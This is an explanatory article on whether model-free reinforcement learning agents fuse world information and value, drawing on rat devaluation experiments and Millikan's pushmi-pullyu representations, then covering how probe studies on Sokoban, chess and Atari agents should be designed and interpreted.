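# Decoding future states and environment variables from the hidden layers of model-free agents

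## Model-free values and the claim that they are fused

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave from reward. The agent tries actions without being shown the right one, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its settings to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In one broad family of methods, called model-based, the agent contains a component that predicts what the environment will do next, such as the next frame of a video game or the next position on a board, and it chooses actions by working through those predictions. In the other, called model-free, the agent has no component built to make such predictions, and training adjusts its estimates of future reward, its tendencies to act, or both.

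So it seems that a model-free agent can learn what is worth doing without learning much about its world. Its estimates of reward would then combine how things are and what is worth pursuing in one quantity, with no way to separate them. Researchers have found more inside such agents than this fused picture would suggest. For example, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and predicted from its hidden layers the directions in which it would later push the boxes. Whether such results count against the fused picture depends on exactly what the picture claims.

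### States, rewards and values

A state is the situation the agent faces, such as a screen or a board position, and an action is something it can do in that state. A reward is a single number, positive or negative, that the agent receives after an action. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, point out that two agents in the same physical world can have different reward functions, neither more "veridical" than the other. The reward defines the agent's goal, while the environment determines everything else. A policy is the rule that gives each action's probability in each state.

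Agents do not usually care only about the next reward. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, define the return from time t as the sum of all rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ is at most 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies three steps ahead contributes 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. The state value is the return an agent can expect from a state when it follows its policy. As Rusanen and colleagues note, a state can yield little reward itself and still have a high value, because rewarding states tend to follow it. The action value, or Q-value, is the equivalent for a single action. *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and Silver, 2015) uses Q(s, a) for the discounted return to expect after action a in state s. Both kinds of value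 depend on how the environment responds to actions, what it rewards and how the agent will behave later. A change in any of these can change the value, and it is impossible to tell from the value alone which one changed.

Q-learning, the method behind the best-known Atari agents, learns action values by repeated small corrections. After action a in state s, the agent observes a reward r and a new state s′, and it revises its estimate:

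Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose an agent estimates the value of "move left" in some state at 2.0. It moves left, receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state where it estimates the value of the best action at 5.0. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the target for the old estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.5. The old estimate is 3.5 below the target, and the agent adds a tenth of that difference, which gives 2.35. Using one estimate to correct another in this way is called bootstrapping.

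The new state enters the calculation only as the number 5.0, the value the agent gives to the best action there. If the agent had landed in a very different state whose best action it also valued at 5.0, the correction would have been the same.

In the simplest version, the agent keeps a table that stores one value for each pair of state and action, and nothing else. A table becomes impractical when the states are screens of pixels. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced DQN (Deep Q-Network), which replaces the table with a neural network that takes in recent screens and computes a value for every action. Training applies the Q-learning correction to past experiences drawn at random from a store. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that the same architecture and training procedure were used for every game, although a network trained for one game could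 not play another well.

The network has several hidden layers between the screen and the values. Their activations are the numbers they compute for a given input, and a table has no counterpart to them. The claim that a model-free agent stores only values was close to a truism for tables, but it is a testable hypothesis for networks.

### Caching and the devaluation test

The idea that model-free values are fused comes largely from neuroscience. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain has two systems for choosing actions and relies on whichever is less uncertain at the time. The prefrontal system searches a tree of possible futures. The dorsolateral striatal system uses what they call caching, which associates an action or a situation with "a scalar summary of its long-run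 future value". Looking up a cached value is quick but inflexible, because the values are "divorced from the outcomes themselves".

Their running example is a hungry rat that can press a lever to drop a food pellet into a magazine, then enter the magazine to eat. A tree-search system stores the structure of the task. Pressing leads to a state in which food is waiting, and entering the magazine from there leads to food and a reward of 1. Entering the magazine first leads to nothing. The caching system stores four numbers. At the start, pressing has a value of 1 and entering the magazine has a value of 0. Once the food has dropped, entering has a value of 1 and pressing has a value of 0. Both systems choose the same actions in the same order, but no entry in the cache is about pellets or records that pressing comes before eating.

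An experiment called outcome devaluation can show the difference. Experimenters first train the rats to press the lever for food. They then devalue the food, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing it with illness. Finally, they return the lever but deliver no food, so the rats cannot learn anything new about what pressing now brings. A rat that searches a tree should follow the branch from lever to pellet, find the pellet worthless and press much less. A rat that acts on a cached value should keep pressing, because its value for pressing has not changed. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual.

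Rats can be sensitive or insensitive to devaluation. After moderate training, devaluing the outcome reduces their lever pressing, but after extensive training on one action for one outcome, it no longer does. If two actions earn two different foods, rats stay sensitive even after extensive training. Entering the magazine, the action closest to the food, also seems to stay sensitive, though Daw and colleagues call the evidence for this less persuasive. Overtrained rats without normal dopamine input to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive, while damage to areas such as the prelimbic cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive.

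Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, state the contrast in stronger terms. They describe model-free values as "free-floating" and model-free predictions as "free of any content other than value". They rely on an experiment that reverses devaluation by making something bad become good. Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a certain lever appeared before a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected drugs that produce a craving for salt, a state the rats had never been in. The first time the lever appeared after that, with no salt delivered, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it nearly as keenly as they did a lever that had always been paired with sugar. A cached value could not have produced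 this, because every past pairing had been unpleasant and the stored number would have been negative. The rats must have retained something about which taste followed the lever.

*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* describes a model-based chooser as combining predicted outcomes with separately learned information about what those outcomes are currently worth. A cache stores the two only as a combined total, so when an outcome's worth changes, only that total can be updated.

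Behaviour is not entirely safe evidence of mechanism, however. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that the same action can come from goal-directed control, habit or both, and that more recent accounts tie habits to repetition itself instead of equating them with model-free learning. A rat that keeps pressing may therefore not be using a stored value. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) applies the devaluation test to artificial agents. After training an agent through the consequences of its actions, the experimenter either sets the reward for the outcome to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The paper cautions that devaluation tasks are simple and that a simple task can have many solutions. Telling the agent also requires an input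 that can carry the message, and a DQN receives only screens.

### Pushmi-pullyu representations

Ten years before Daw and colleagues, the philosopher Ruth Millikan described a similar kind of representation in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995). She starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can serve as an inventory or as a shopping list. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the error is in the list when it is an inventory and in the bag when it is a shopping list. The inventory is descriptive and the shopping list is directive. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, quotes Butlin's version of the distinction, in which descriptive content can be true or false, while directive content specifies what the systems that use it should do and can be satisfied or unsatisfied.

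Millikan proposes that some representations both describe and direct. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her first example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call describes where food is, since it works properly only if there is food where the hen is, and it also directs the chicks to come. Most importantly, the call connects directly with the chick's action: "where the hen finds food, there the chick will go". The chick does not first form a belief that food is over there, retrieve a desire to eat and infer that it should go.

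Millikan denies that such a call is a description and an instruction packed together. She considers a pushmi-pullyu representation more primitive than either, because an animal can use it without any capacity for practical inference. An animal needs some of that capacity to use a pure description, which it must combine with a goal, or a pure goal, which it must combine with facts.

A cached action value is much like this. It varies with the environment, so if food becomes more likely at the end of the left-hand path, the value of going left will rise with experience. It also guides the agent, which in the simplest case takes the action with the highest value. No separate desire is needed, because the value already includes the worth of the food. Rusanen and colleagues emphasise the directive role, calling value estimates goal-directed representations that succeed by maximising reward rather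 than by being accurate. That seems to understate the descriptive role. The gap of 3.5 in the Q-learning step above measured how wrong an estimate had been, and the method consists of reducing such gaps.

An action value differs from the hen's call in two ways. The call says that there is food here, which can be stated without mentioning anyone's goals, whereas an action value describes expected reward, which is already defined by what the agent is after. A chick also responds to a single call, but an agent with action values compares several of them before it moves, which is at least a small step towards deliberation.

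In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, then theories that explain content by biological function, such as Millikan's, imply that every representation is. The label would then hardly distinguish a cached value from anything else. The claim that model-free values are fused does not depend on whether this objection succeeds, because it requires only that the descriptive and directive parts of such a value are not available separately. What it would take to show, to a philosopher's satisfaction, that they are available separately is a further question.

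Millikan suggests that human intentions are also pushmi-pullyu representations. An intention guides what a person does and represents what the future will contain, so the person can fit further plans around it. It describes and directs the same action, whereas the hen's call describes one thing and directs another. Representations of an agent's own future moves, like those Bush and colleagues decoded in Sokoban, could resemble intentions in this way, as predictions that come true because the agent acts on them.

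### One number from two facts

Suppose a network has to value a walk to a feeding place, and the correct output is the probability of reaching food there multiplied by the food's worth. If the probability is 0.5 and the worth is 8 at one place, and the probability is 0.8 and the worth is 5 at another, the correct output is 4 for both. Someone who sees only the output cannot tell the two places apart. Probability and worth are therefore fused in the output, though they might still be separate in the network's hidden layers.

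The network's earlier layers may represent the two places quite differently. If one unit carries the chance and another the worth, their activations are 0.5 and 8 for the first place and 0.8 and 5 for the second, and anyone with access to that layer can recover both quantities. But the network could instead have learned the right value for each scene it meets, in which case its hidden layers would identify the scene without representing the chance of food in general. Training corrects only the output, so it doesn't directly favor either arrangement. The first is more plausible if the network must give correct values for many new combinations of chance and worth, because it will then have to respond to both. But it could respond to both and still mix them from the first layer onwards.

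Now suppose the worth of the food at both places drops to 2. The correct values become 1.0 and 1.6, so the second place is better. A network with separate units for chance and worth still has half of what it needs, because the chances have not changed. But if nothing in its input signals the new worth, or if the old worth is built into its weights, both outputs stay at 4 until further training changes them.

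"Fused" can mean any of three things in this example. The division and labels below are this reference's own, not taken from the works above.

Under the output reading, the claim is that nobody can tell from a value alone which facts and what worth went into it. This is true of a single value because different combinations of facts and worth can give the same number, as the example of the two feeding places shows. Values for many states and actions narrow the possibilities, but different environments can still give exactly the same values.

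The hidden-layer reading holds that the activations behind the value estimate also contain no information about the world that one could separate from its value to the agent. We cannot settle this by arithmetic and have to examine the activations. This is not straightforward, because the input screen already contains a great deal of information about the game, and some of it will survive into the first layers whatever the network does with it.

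According to the use reading, when the reward changes, the agent cannot apply what it has learned about the world to a new purpose without learning again. Devaluation experiments test this claim, which is the one Daw and colleagues cared about most. They call the failure to respond at once to a revalued outcome "the defining behavioral characteristic of habitual control".

An agent could be a counterexample to the hidden-layer reading and still fit the use reading. Its activations might clearly encode where the food is and how likely the agent is to reach it, yet the agent might keep walking to food that had become worthless. The reverse is harder to imagine, because an agent that adjusts immediately to a new reward must have kept some information about outcomes, unless its training had already covered the change.

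Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, illustrate both possibilities with an imaginary agent that walks to the office by way of a café. One route has length 4 and passes a café with coffee rated 3 stars. If the agent weights distance at −1.5 and coffee at 1, the route is worth (−1.5 × 4) + (1 × 3) = −3, and a value-based model-free agent stores only that −3 about the route. An agent with *successor features* stores the distance, coffee quality and food quality as separate numbers, here 4, 3 and 5, and combines them using its current weights. When it is hungry and also weights food at 1, it can revalue the route at 2 without new learning. Barreto and colleagues call this an "unpacked" version of the model-free agent. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) places successor representations between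 the model-free and model-based extremes.

They built a version of this agent for a 10-by-10 grid containing two kinds of object, coffee and food. It learned one policy for seeking coffee and another for seeking food. When it had to collect coffee while avoiding food, it did reasonably well from the start, although it had never learned to avoid anything. An ordinary Q-learning agent performed very poorly on that task at first and overtook it only after much training.

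Barreto and colleagues also mention a cruder solution, in which a model-free agent learns the best route for every set of preferences, with the preferences as part of its input. This takes a long time, and no agent can finish if there are infinitely many possible preferences. But within the range it was trained on, such an agent would respond to a change in preferences without having separated its values into parts. So success on a devaluation test counts against the use reading only when the new reward lies outside that range.

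### The agents that researchers have opened

The rat experiments and the comparison with pushmi-pullyu representations are about action values, but most of the networks in the decoding literature are not action-value networks.

| Agent | Tasks | What the network outputs | How it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Atari 2600 games | An action value for each action | Q-learning on stored experience |
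| DRC | Sokoban and other puzzles, some Atari games | A policy and a state value | Actor-critic training from reward, with no model of the environment |
| AlphaZero's network | Chess, shogi, Go | A policy and a state value | Self-play, with moves from a tree search that uses the rules of the game |

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a recurrent network that runs several rounds of computation before each move. Guez and colleagues reported that their best version solved 99% of Sokoban test levels after a billion steps of training. Bush and colleagues examined an agent with the same basic design, trained for 250 million steps.

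The DRC agent draws its actions from the policy output, without using the state value. The value serves as a baseline during training. After an action, the update subtracts the network's value estimate from the return and uses the difference to make that action more or less likely in future. Once training is over, removing the value output would not change how the agent plays. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that methods of this type are still not free of value, because they need it for learning even though they do not need an explicit representation of it for acting.

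The DRC state value is a poor candidate for a pushmi-pullyu representation because it describes how much reward is coming but does not direct the agent's choice of action. The policy directs that choice, but it carries even less information about the world than an action value does. A probability of 0.9 for "left" does not indicate whether the reason is a box, a wall or a target. If description and direction are fused in this agent, they are fused in the policy, and the interesting question is what the network computes in order to produce it.

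*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) contrasts model-free agents with agents that have a perfect model of their world. AlphaZero as a whole belongs in the second group, because its search uses the rules of the game to work out where each move would lead. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it searched about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with about 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish. AlphaZero's network has no component that predicts positions, but it learns to imitate the moves the search prefers and to predict who will win the resulting games, so the rules shape everything it learns from. Finding a chess concept in its hidden layers is therefore weaker evidence about what reward alone can teach than finding one in a DQN or DRC agent would be.

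Most of the evidence comes from networks that do not output action values, although the claim that values are fused was originally about action values. The findings from Sokoban and chess can still show that a network's hidden layers may carry rich information about its environment even when its output conveys almost none of it. To extend these findings to action values, one has to either argue that training on Q-values would produce similar hidden layers or examine the hidden layers of the Atari agents directly.

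## What a probe measures and which comparisons it needs

A hidden layer's activations have no labels showing which of them, if any, concern a box or a ball. To find out, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts a variable the researchers choose. Accurate predictions are evidence that the activations carry information about the variable, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced the same accuracy.

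### Fitting a linear probe

Bush and colleagues studied a Sokoban agent that plays on an 8-by-8 board. Each layer of its network holds 32 numbers, or channels, for every square. One of the variables they probed for is the direction the next box to leave a given square will go. It has five classes: up, down, left, right and never.

They froze the network's weights while the probe was learning and recorded the network's activations at each move as the agent played 3,000 episodes. They could label the moves only after each episode ended, because until then a box might still leave its square. The episodes contained about 106,600 moves, which gave about 6.8 million labelled examples, one for each of the board's 64 squares at each move.

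For each class k, a linear probe has one weight vector w_k, here with 32 entries. It multiplies each activation in the vector g by the matching weight and adds up the products:

logit_k = w_k · g

The probe predicts the class with the highest logit. For example, if there were two channels instead of 32, with activations of (2, 1), weights of (0.5, −1) for "left" would give a logit of 0. Weights of (1, 0.5) for "never" would give 2.5, so the probe would predict "never" rather than "left". Training turns the logits into probabilities and adjusts the weights to make the correct labels more probable. The probe has 32 weights for each of the five classes, or 160 parameters in total, and uses the same weights on every square. Bush and colleagues call this a 1x1 probe because it takes the activations at a single square as input. Their 3x3 probe also takes the activations at the eight surrounding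 squares, so it has 1,440 parameters.

They then tested the probes on 1,000 new episodes played on separate levels. Successive boards in an episode differ by a single move, so a random split of the recorded boards would have put near-copies of the training examples into the test set, and a probe could have scored well by memorisation.

### Accuracy and macro F1

In most Sokoban levels the boxes cross only a few squares, and nearly all the others are labelled "never". Suppose that 900 of 1,000 squares are labelled "never" and 25 are labelled with each of the four directions. A probe that always predicts "never" is right 90% of the time without using the agent's activations. Suppose a second probe correctly labels 20 of the 25 squares for each direction, but also wrongly assigns each direction to 20 "never" squares. It gets 820 "never" squares and 80 direction squares right, so its accuracy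 is also 90%.

Macro F1 distinguishes the two. For each class, precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of that class's squares that the probe labels correctly. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes.

| | Always "never" | Finds most pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
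| F1 for "never" | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| F1 for each direction | 0 | 0.62 |
| Macro F1 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

Bush and colleagues got a result close to the first column when they trained a 1x1 probe on the raw board instead of the activations. For box pushes, the probe found 99.8% of the "never" squares, but its F1 was 0 for up, down and left and 0.31 for right. They report a precision of 1 for the three directions with an F1 of 0, presumably by a convention for classes that a probe never predicts, so precision alone is no more reliable than accuracy alone.

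### Why a good score can mean little

In Sokoban, the next board depends only on the current board and the agent's move. If the agent always makes the same move on a given board, the current board determines every later move and board in the episode. Whether the next box to leave a particular square will go left is then a property of the current board, though a complicated one. A large enough probe could learn to compute it from the raw board by working out the agent's moves one after another, without any input from the agent's network.

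The actual DRC agent differs slightly from this. Its next move depends on memory carried over from earlier moves as well as on the board, and it samples each move from a probability distribution, which limits how well any probe can predict it. Even with these differences, a probe's score can't be interpreted without a comparison.

A hidden layer cannot hold more information about a variable than the input and memory from which the network computed it. Information here means mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the variable. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language research, Belinkov (2021) notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating this quantity. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) observe that if the activations preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive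 probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

A probe can therefore show only that the network has put the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. This is still useful to know, because a unit in the next layer also begins by taking a weighted sum of activations, so it could pick up whatever a linear probe can read. But a high score doesn't establish that training put the information into that form, because several other things can raise a probe's score.

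### Comparing with the raw input

We can't learn anything about the network from a high probe score if the variable is easy to read from the screen. Training the same kind of probe on the raw input shows whether it is. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) make this comparison for AlphaZero in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of pieces. They treat the board as layer 0 and train a probe on it just as they do on every later layer.

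A baseline probe trained on the raw input can be too easy to beat. Bush and colleagues used a symbolic version of Sokoban that encodes each square as a one-hot vector over the seven things it can contain. A 1x1 probe reads one square at a time, so on this input it can give only seven different outputs. It must treat every box that is off a target alike, whatever walls and targets surround it. The network's 32 activations at the same square also carry information from elsewhere on the board. Outscoring this baseline therefore shows that the network brings information from other squares to that one, but it is far from showing that the network has computed a route.

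With a 3x3 window, the raw-board probe's F1 rises to about 0.4 for each push direction. Bush and colleagues also tried windows of up to 7x7, which helped the raw-board probe far more than the probes on activations, though the activation probes still scored much higher. But a linear probe on the raw board can express a condition such as "a box here and a wall there" only as a sum of separate contributions. A small neural network trained on the raw board with the same labels would be a more demanding comparison. Belinkov describes such dedicated models as an upper bound, since they show how well anyone could predict the variable from the input.

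### Comparing with an untrained network

A network with random weights also transforms its input, which makes some variables easier to read. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) measured the size of this effect in 22 Atari games. The researchers used commented game code to find which of the console's 128 bytes of memory stored variables such as character positions, the score and the clock. They then trained linear probes to predict those bytes from the output of various image-processing networks, none of which had learned from reward.

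Anand and colleagues measured how well game variables could be recovered from frames of random play. Guessing each variable's most common value gave a mean F1 of 0.14, probes on an untrained convolutional network reached 0.44, and training the network and probe together on the correct labels reached 0.82. The architecture alone therefore accounted for about 44% of the gap between guessing and full supervision. The untrained network's F1 was 0.58 for scores, clocks and lives, but only 0.19 for small objects such as balls and missiles. So if a probe on a trained DQN recovered the score display with an F1 of 0.58, that would not be evidence that the DQN had learned to track the score.

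Comparing a trained agent with an untrained network is harder when the probe predicts the agent's own moves, because the untrained network's policy is nearly random and so hard for any probe to predict. A fair comparison gives the untrained network the boards from the trained agent's episodes and probes it for the trained agent's moves. In a related test, Bush and colleagues fitted new probes to versions of the agent saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The scores rose mostly early on, which ties them to training. However, each version generated its own episodes and labels, so some of the rise could have come from the agent's behaviour becoming more regular and easier to predict.

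### Control labels

A probe might also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang devised a check for this while studying ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its vector. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of the same 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can only learn them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

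A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity can also correct the comparison with an untrained network. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer reached 96.6% accuracy on real tags, and one on an untrained counterpart reached 96.3%. Accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained network and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words, and that the trained layer made words harder to recognise but contained better information for predicting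 tags.

Belinkov remarks that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words, and a board has no obvious equivalent of a word. Lovering and colleagues instead applied one random rearrangement of the cells to every Hex board in their data, ran the scrambled boards through the network, and trained new probes to predict the original labels. The rearrangement is reversible, so the boards still contain the same information, but it removes the patterns that matter in Hex. Unlike with random labels, a probe may fail on scrambled boards because the network responds poorly to positions unlike any it has encountered, so a failure is weak evidence of how much the probe can memorise.

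A more recent design might suit games better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes language models at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, where a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that knowing the position no longer helps tell them apart. A probe could use a similar shortcut in Sokoban. Few pushes remain late in a solved episode, so the probe could gain from any sign that the game is nearly over. Shuffling labels among boards from the same step would expose this shortcut.

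*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones, as the check on high probe accuracy. This check assumes that success on random labels must come from the probe, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. Its probe, which works by prompting a language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. If the activations identify each word, they also in some sense contain any label that depends only on the word.

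### How large a probe should be

Restricting the probe's size is the most direct way to limit memorising. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of their larger probe from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on the random tags fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, while accuracy on the real tags barely changed. Dropout, which disables random units during training, did not reliably help. The 1x1 Sokoban probe has 160 parameters for millions of labelled squares, so it can memorise very little.

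However, a small probe can miss information. On the harder task of finding which word in a sentence governs which, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% and a simpler one scored 89.0%. A low score from a linear probe therefore does not prove that a variable is absent. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues favour the most complex probe because it gives the best estimate of how much information is present. He also describes compromises, such as reporting accuracy for a range of probe sizes.

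Small probes are the better choice for the fused picture. In a deterministic game, a probe of unlimited power would decode information about the world from any layer that preserved the input, so its success could not be evidence against the hidden-layer reading.

### Present, past, future and counterfactual variables

Probe studies also differ in what they decode, and four kinds of target bear differently on the fused picture.

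| Target | Sokoban example | How the experimenter gets the label |
|---|---|---|
| Current variable | There is a box on this square | Look at the present board |
| Past variable | There was a box on this square ten moves ago | Look back through the recording |
| Own-policy prediction | The agent will push a box left off this square | Wait for the episode to end |
| Counterfactual outcome | Where the box would be if the agent pushed it right, which it will not do | Restore this board, make the move and look |

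The Atari memory bytes are current variables, as are the Hex patterns that Lovering and colleagues probe for. The input often shows such variables directly, so the raw-input and untrained-network comparisons matter most for them. Decoding a past variable is evidence of memory only if the variable can no longer be inferred from the current input, as when an object has left the screen. A recurrent network such as DRC can retain such a variable for a long time, but a DQN receives only the last few screens.

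Own-policy predictions cover only the future that the agent will bring about. Suppose an agent always turns left at a fork and finds food five steps later. Its activations could encode "left, then food in five steps" and contain nothing about the right-hand path. A probe would then decode the agent's future perfectly, but the agent would have no basis for choosing what to do if the food on the left became worthless. A transition model also covers the right-hand path, and Daw and colleagues' tree-searching rat uses such a model after devaluation. A decoded counterfactual would therefore be stronger evidence against the use reading than a decoded prediction of the agent's own moves.

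Some counterfactuals are equivalent to variables in the current state. For example, a box pushed right will move unless there is a wall or another box immediately to its right, so a probe that decodes whether the push would succeed may only be decoding what is in that square. The board after several moves that the agent would not make is a harder target, but it is also a function of the current board and needs the same comparisons.

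### Information that the agent does not use

Even a variable that passes every comparison may play no part in what the agent does. Suppose an Atari network has 512 units in its last hidden layer and computes four action values from them as weighted sums:

Q = Wh + b

Here h is the vector of 512 activations, W is a 4 × 512 weight matrix, and b contains a constant for each action. Adding a change d to the activations leaves all four values unchanged whenever Wd = 0. This condition gives four equations in 512 unknowns, so its solutions form a space of at least 508 dimensions. A decoded variable may lie entirely within that space.

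For example, suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, an action value equals h₁ + h₂, and a probe computes h₁ − h₂. Activations of (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give an action value of 4, but the probe outputs 2 for the first and −2 for the second. This action value does not depend on h₁ − h₂, whatever that difference encodes.

The opposite extreme, where a probe's weight vector is a linear combination of the four rows of W, matters just as much for the fused picture. The probe's logit is then a weighted sum of the action values plus a constant, so the probe decodes nothing beyond what those values already contain. Training another probe on the four action values alone would detect this. A variable counts against the hidden-layer reading only if a probe can decode it better from the hidden layer than from the action values.

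The calculation may include changes in the 508 dimensions that cannot occur, because in many networks a unit's activation cannot fall below zero. It also covers only the last hidden layer at a single moment. In a recurrent network like DRC, activations that do not affect the current move can still affect a later one.

Trained networks seem to encode information they make little use of. Belinkov reports that when Ravichander and colleagues trained language models on data in which a property was useless for the task, probes could still learn to predict that property from the activations. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting the directions they found. Removing a property that probes had predicted well did not always reduce the model's performance much. Giulianelli and colleagues got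 a more encouraging result when they used a probe to adjust activations that encoded whether a subject was singular or plural. The adjustment had little effect on the model's overall performance but improved it on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement.

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that information "may be encoded but not used" and add behavioural tests, in which AlphaZero loses the game unless it plays the moves that a concept calls for. Passing these tests shows that the agent can act on the concept, but it might do so through activations other than those the probe read. Lovering and colleagues say they did not test for a causal link. Testing for one requires changing the decoded activations and observing what the agent does, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

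## Decoding the current state in Atari and navigation agents

A network that plays Breakout receives the ball's position at every step because the ball is on the screen. If a probe finds that position in a hidden layer, the earlier layers may simply have passed it along. By contrast, a wall that an agent has bumped into but can't see appears in none of its inputs, so if a probe finds the wall's position in the activations, the network must have inferred it from earlier inputs and retained it. The Atari studies mostly concern visible variables, and the best evidence on unseen ones comes from agents that navigate without sight.

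Whether a variable is visible depends on the agent's input. One frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. DQN receives the four most recent frames, so it can work out the direction by comparing them. An agent that received one frame at a time would need memory to do this.

### Maps of DQN's last hidden layer

The first attempts to see inside DQN mapped its activations in two dimensions. Mnih and colleagues (2015) used t-SNE, which places points from a high-dimensional space on a plane while keeping close neighbours together as far as possible. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) applied t-SNE to 120,000 game states, each described by the 512 activations of DQN's last hidden layer, and coloured the points by variables extracted from the frames, such as the player's position or the number of lives left. If the states with two lives left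 form a separate cluster, the activations vary with the number of lives. Zahavy and colleagues found these variables very useful for interpreting the maps, but extracting them required hand-written code.

They also looked at how play moved between clusters, and interpreted clusters with clear entrances and exits as skills. A follow-up, *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016), automated this step and turned the maps for two Atari games into a model of the agent's dynamics, in which each transition is a move from one cluster to another. The researchers built this model themselves from recordings of the agent's play, so it does not show that DQN contains a transition model.

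A coloured map is also weak evidence about visible variables. It isn't scored on new data, and screens that look alike might well be neighbours on a map of raw pixels too.

*An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) compares agents on a map made by applying t-SNE to the contents of the console's memory, without using any network's activations. In the submarine game Seaquest, two agents trained by different methods visited much the same region of the map, while a third, trained by Ape-X, a variant of DQN, visited a different one.

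### Single neurons in the Atari Model Zoo

The zoo is a collection of agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 games, with at least three training runs for each algorithm that Such and colleagues ran themselves. Three of the algorithms, DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X, learn action values. Two others learn a policy and a state value, and two evolve the network's weights by random variation and selection. For each frozen network, the zoo also stores 2,500 steps of play, including the screens, the console's memory and the hidden activations. These data could be used for a probe study, but Such and colleagues looked at individual neurons instead.

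In one study, the best example of a neuron that responds to a game object is in the third convolutional layer of an Ape-X agent that plays Seaquest. The researchers noticed it while watching videos of the network's activations beside the game, and it seemed to respond to submarines. The patches of screen that activated it most strongly did show submarines. They found no such neuron in the evolved networks, whose activations seemed more spread out.

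Inspecting the patches that activate a neuron most strongly tests its precision at the top of its range, but not its recall. Even if all of these patches show submarines, the neuron may barely respond to many other submarines, which would not be among the selected patches.

Such and colleagues also generated images that would activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. For one output neuron of a Rainbow agent, the image suggested submarine locations and the seabed. They could not interpret the images generated for DQN's action values. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, one Rainbow neuron seemed to respond to the lanes. All of these features are visible on the screen. Such and colleagues present the analyses as initial explorations.

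### Predicting the contents of the console's memory

The Atari Annotated RAM Interface, the source of the memory labels described earlier, makes it possible to quantify such impressions. Anand and colleagues labelled 308 variables across its 22 games. For each variable that varied enough to be worth predicting, they trained a linear probe with 256 outputs, one for every value a byte can take. They trained on 35,000 frames and tested on 10,000, with no frame in both sets.

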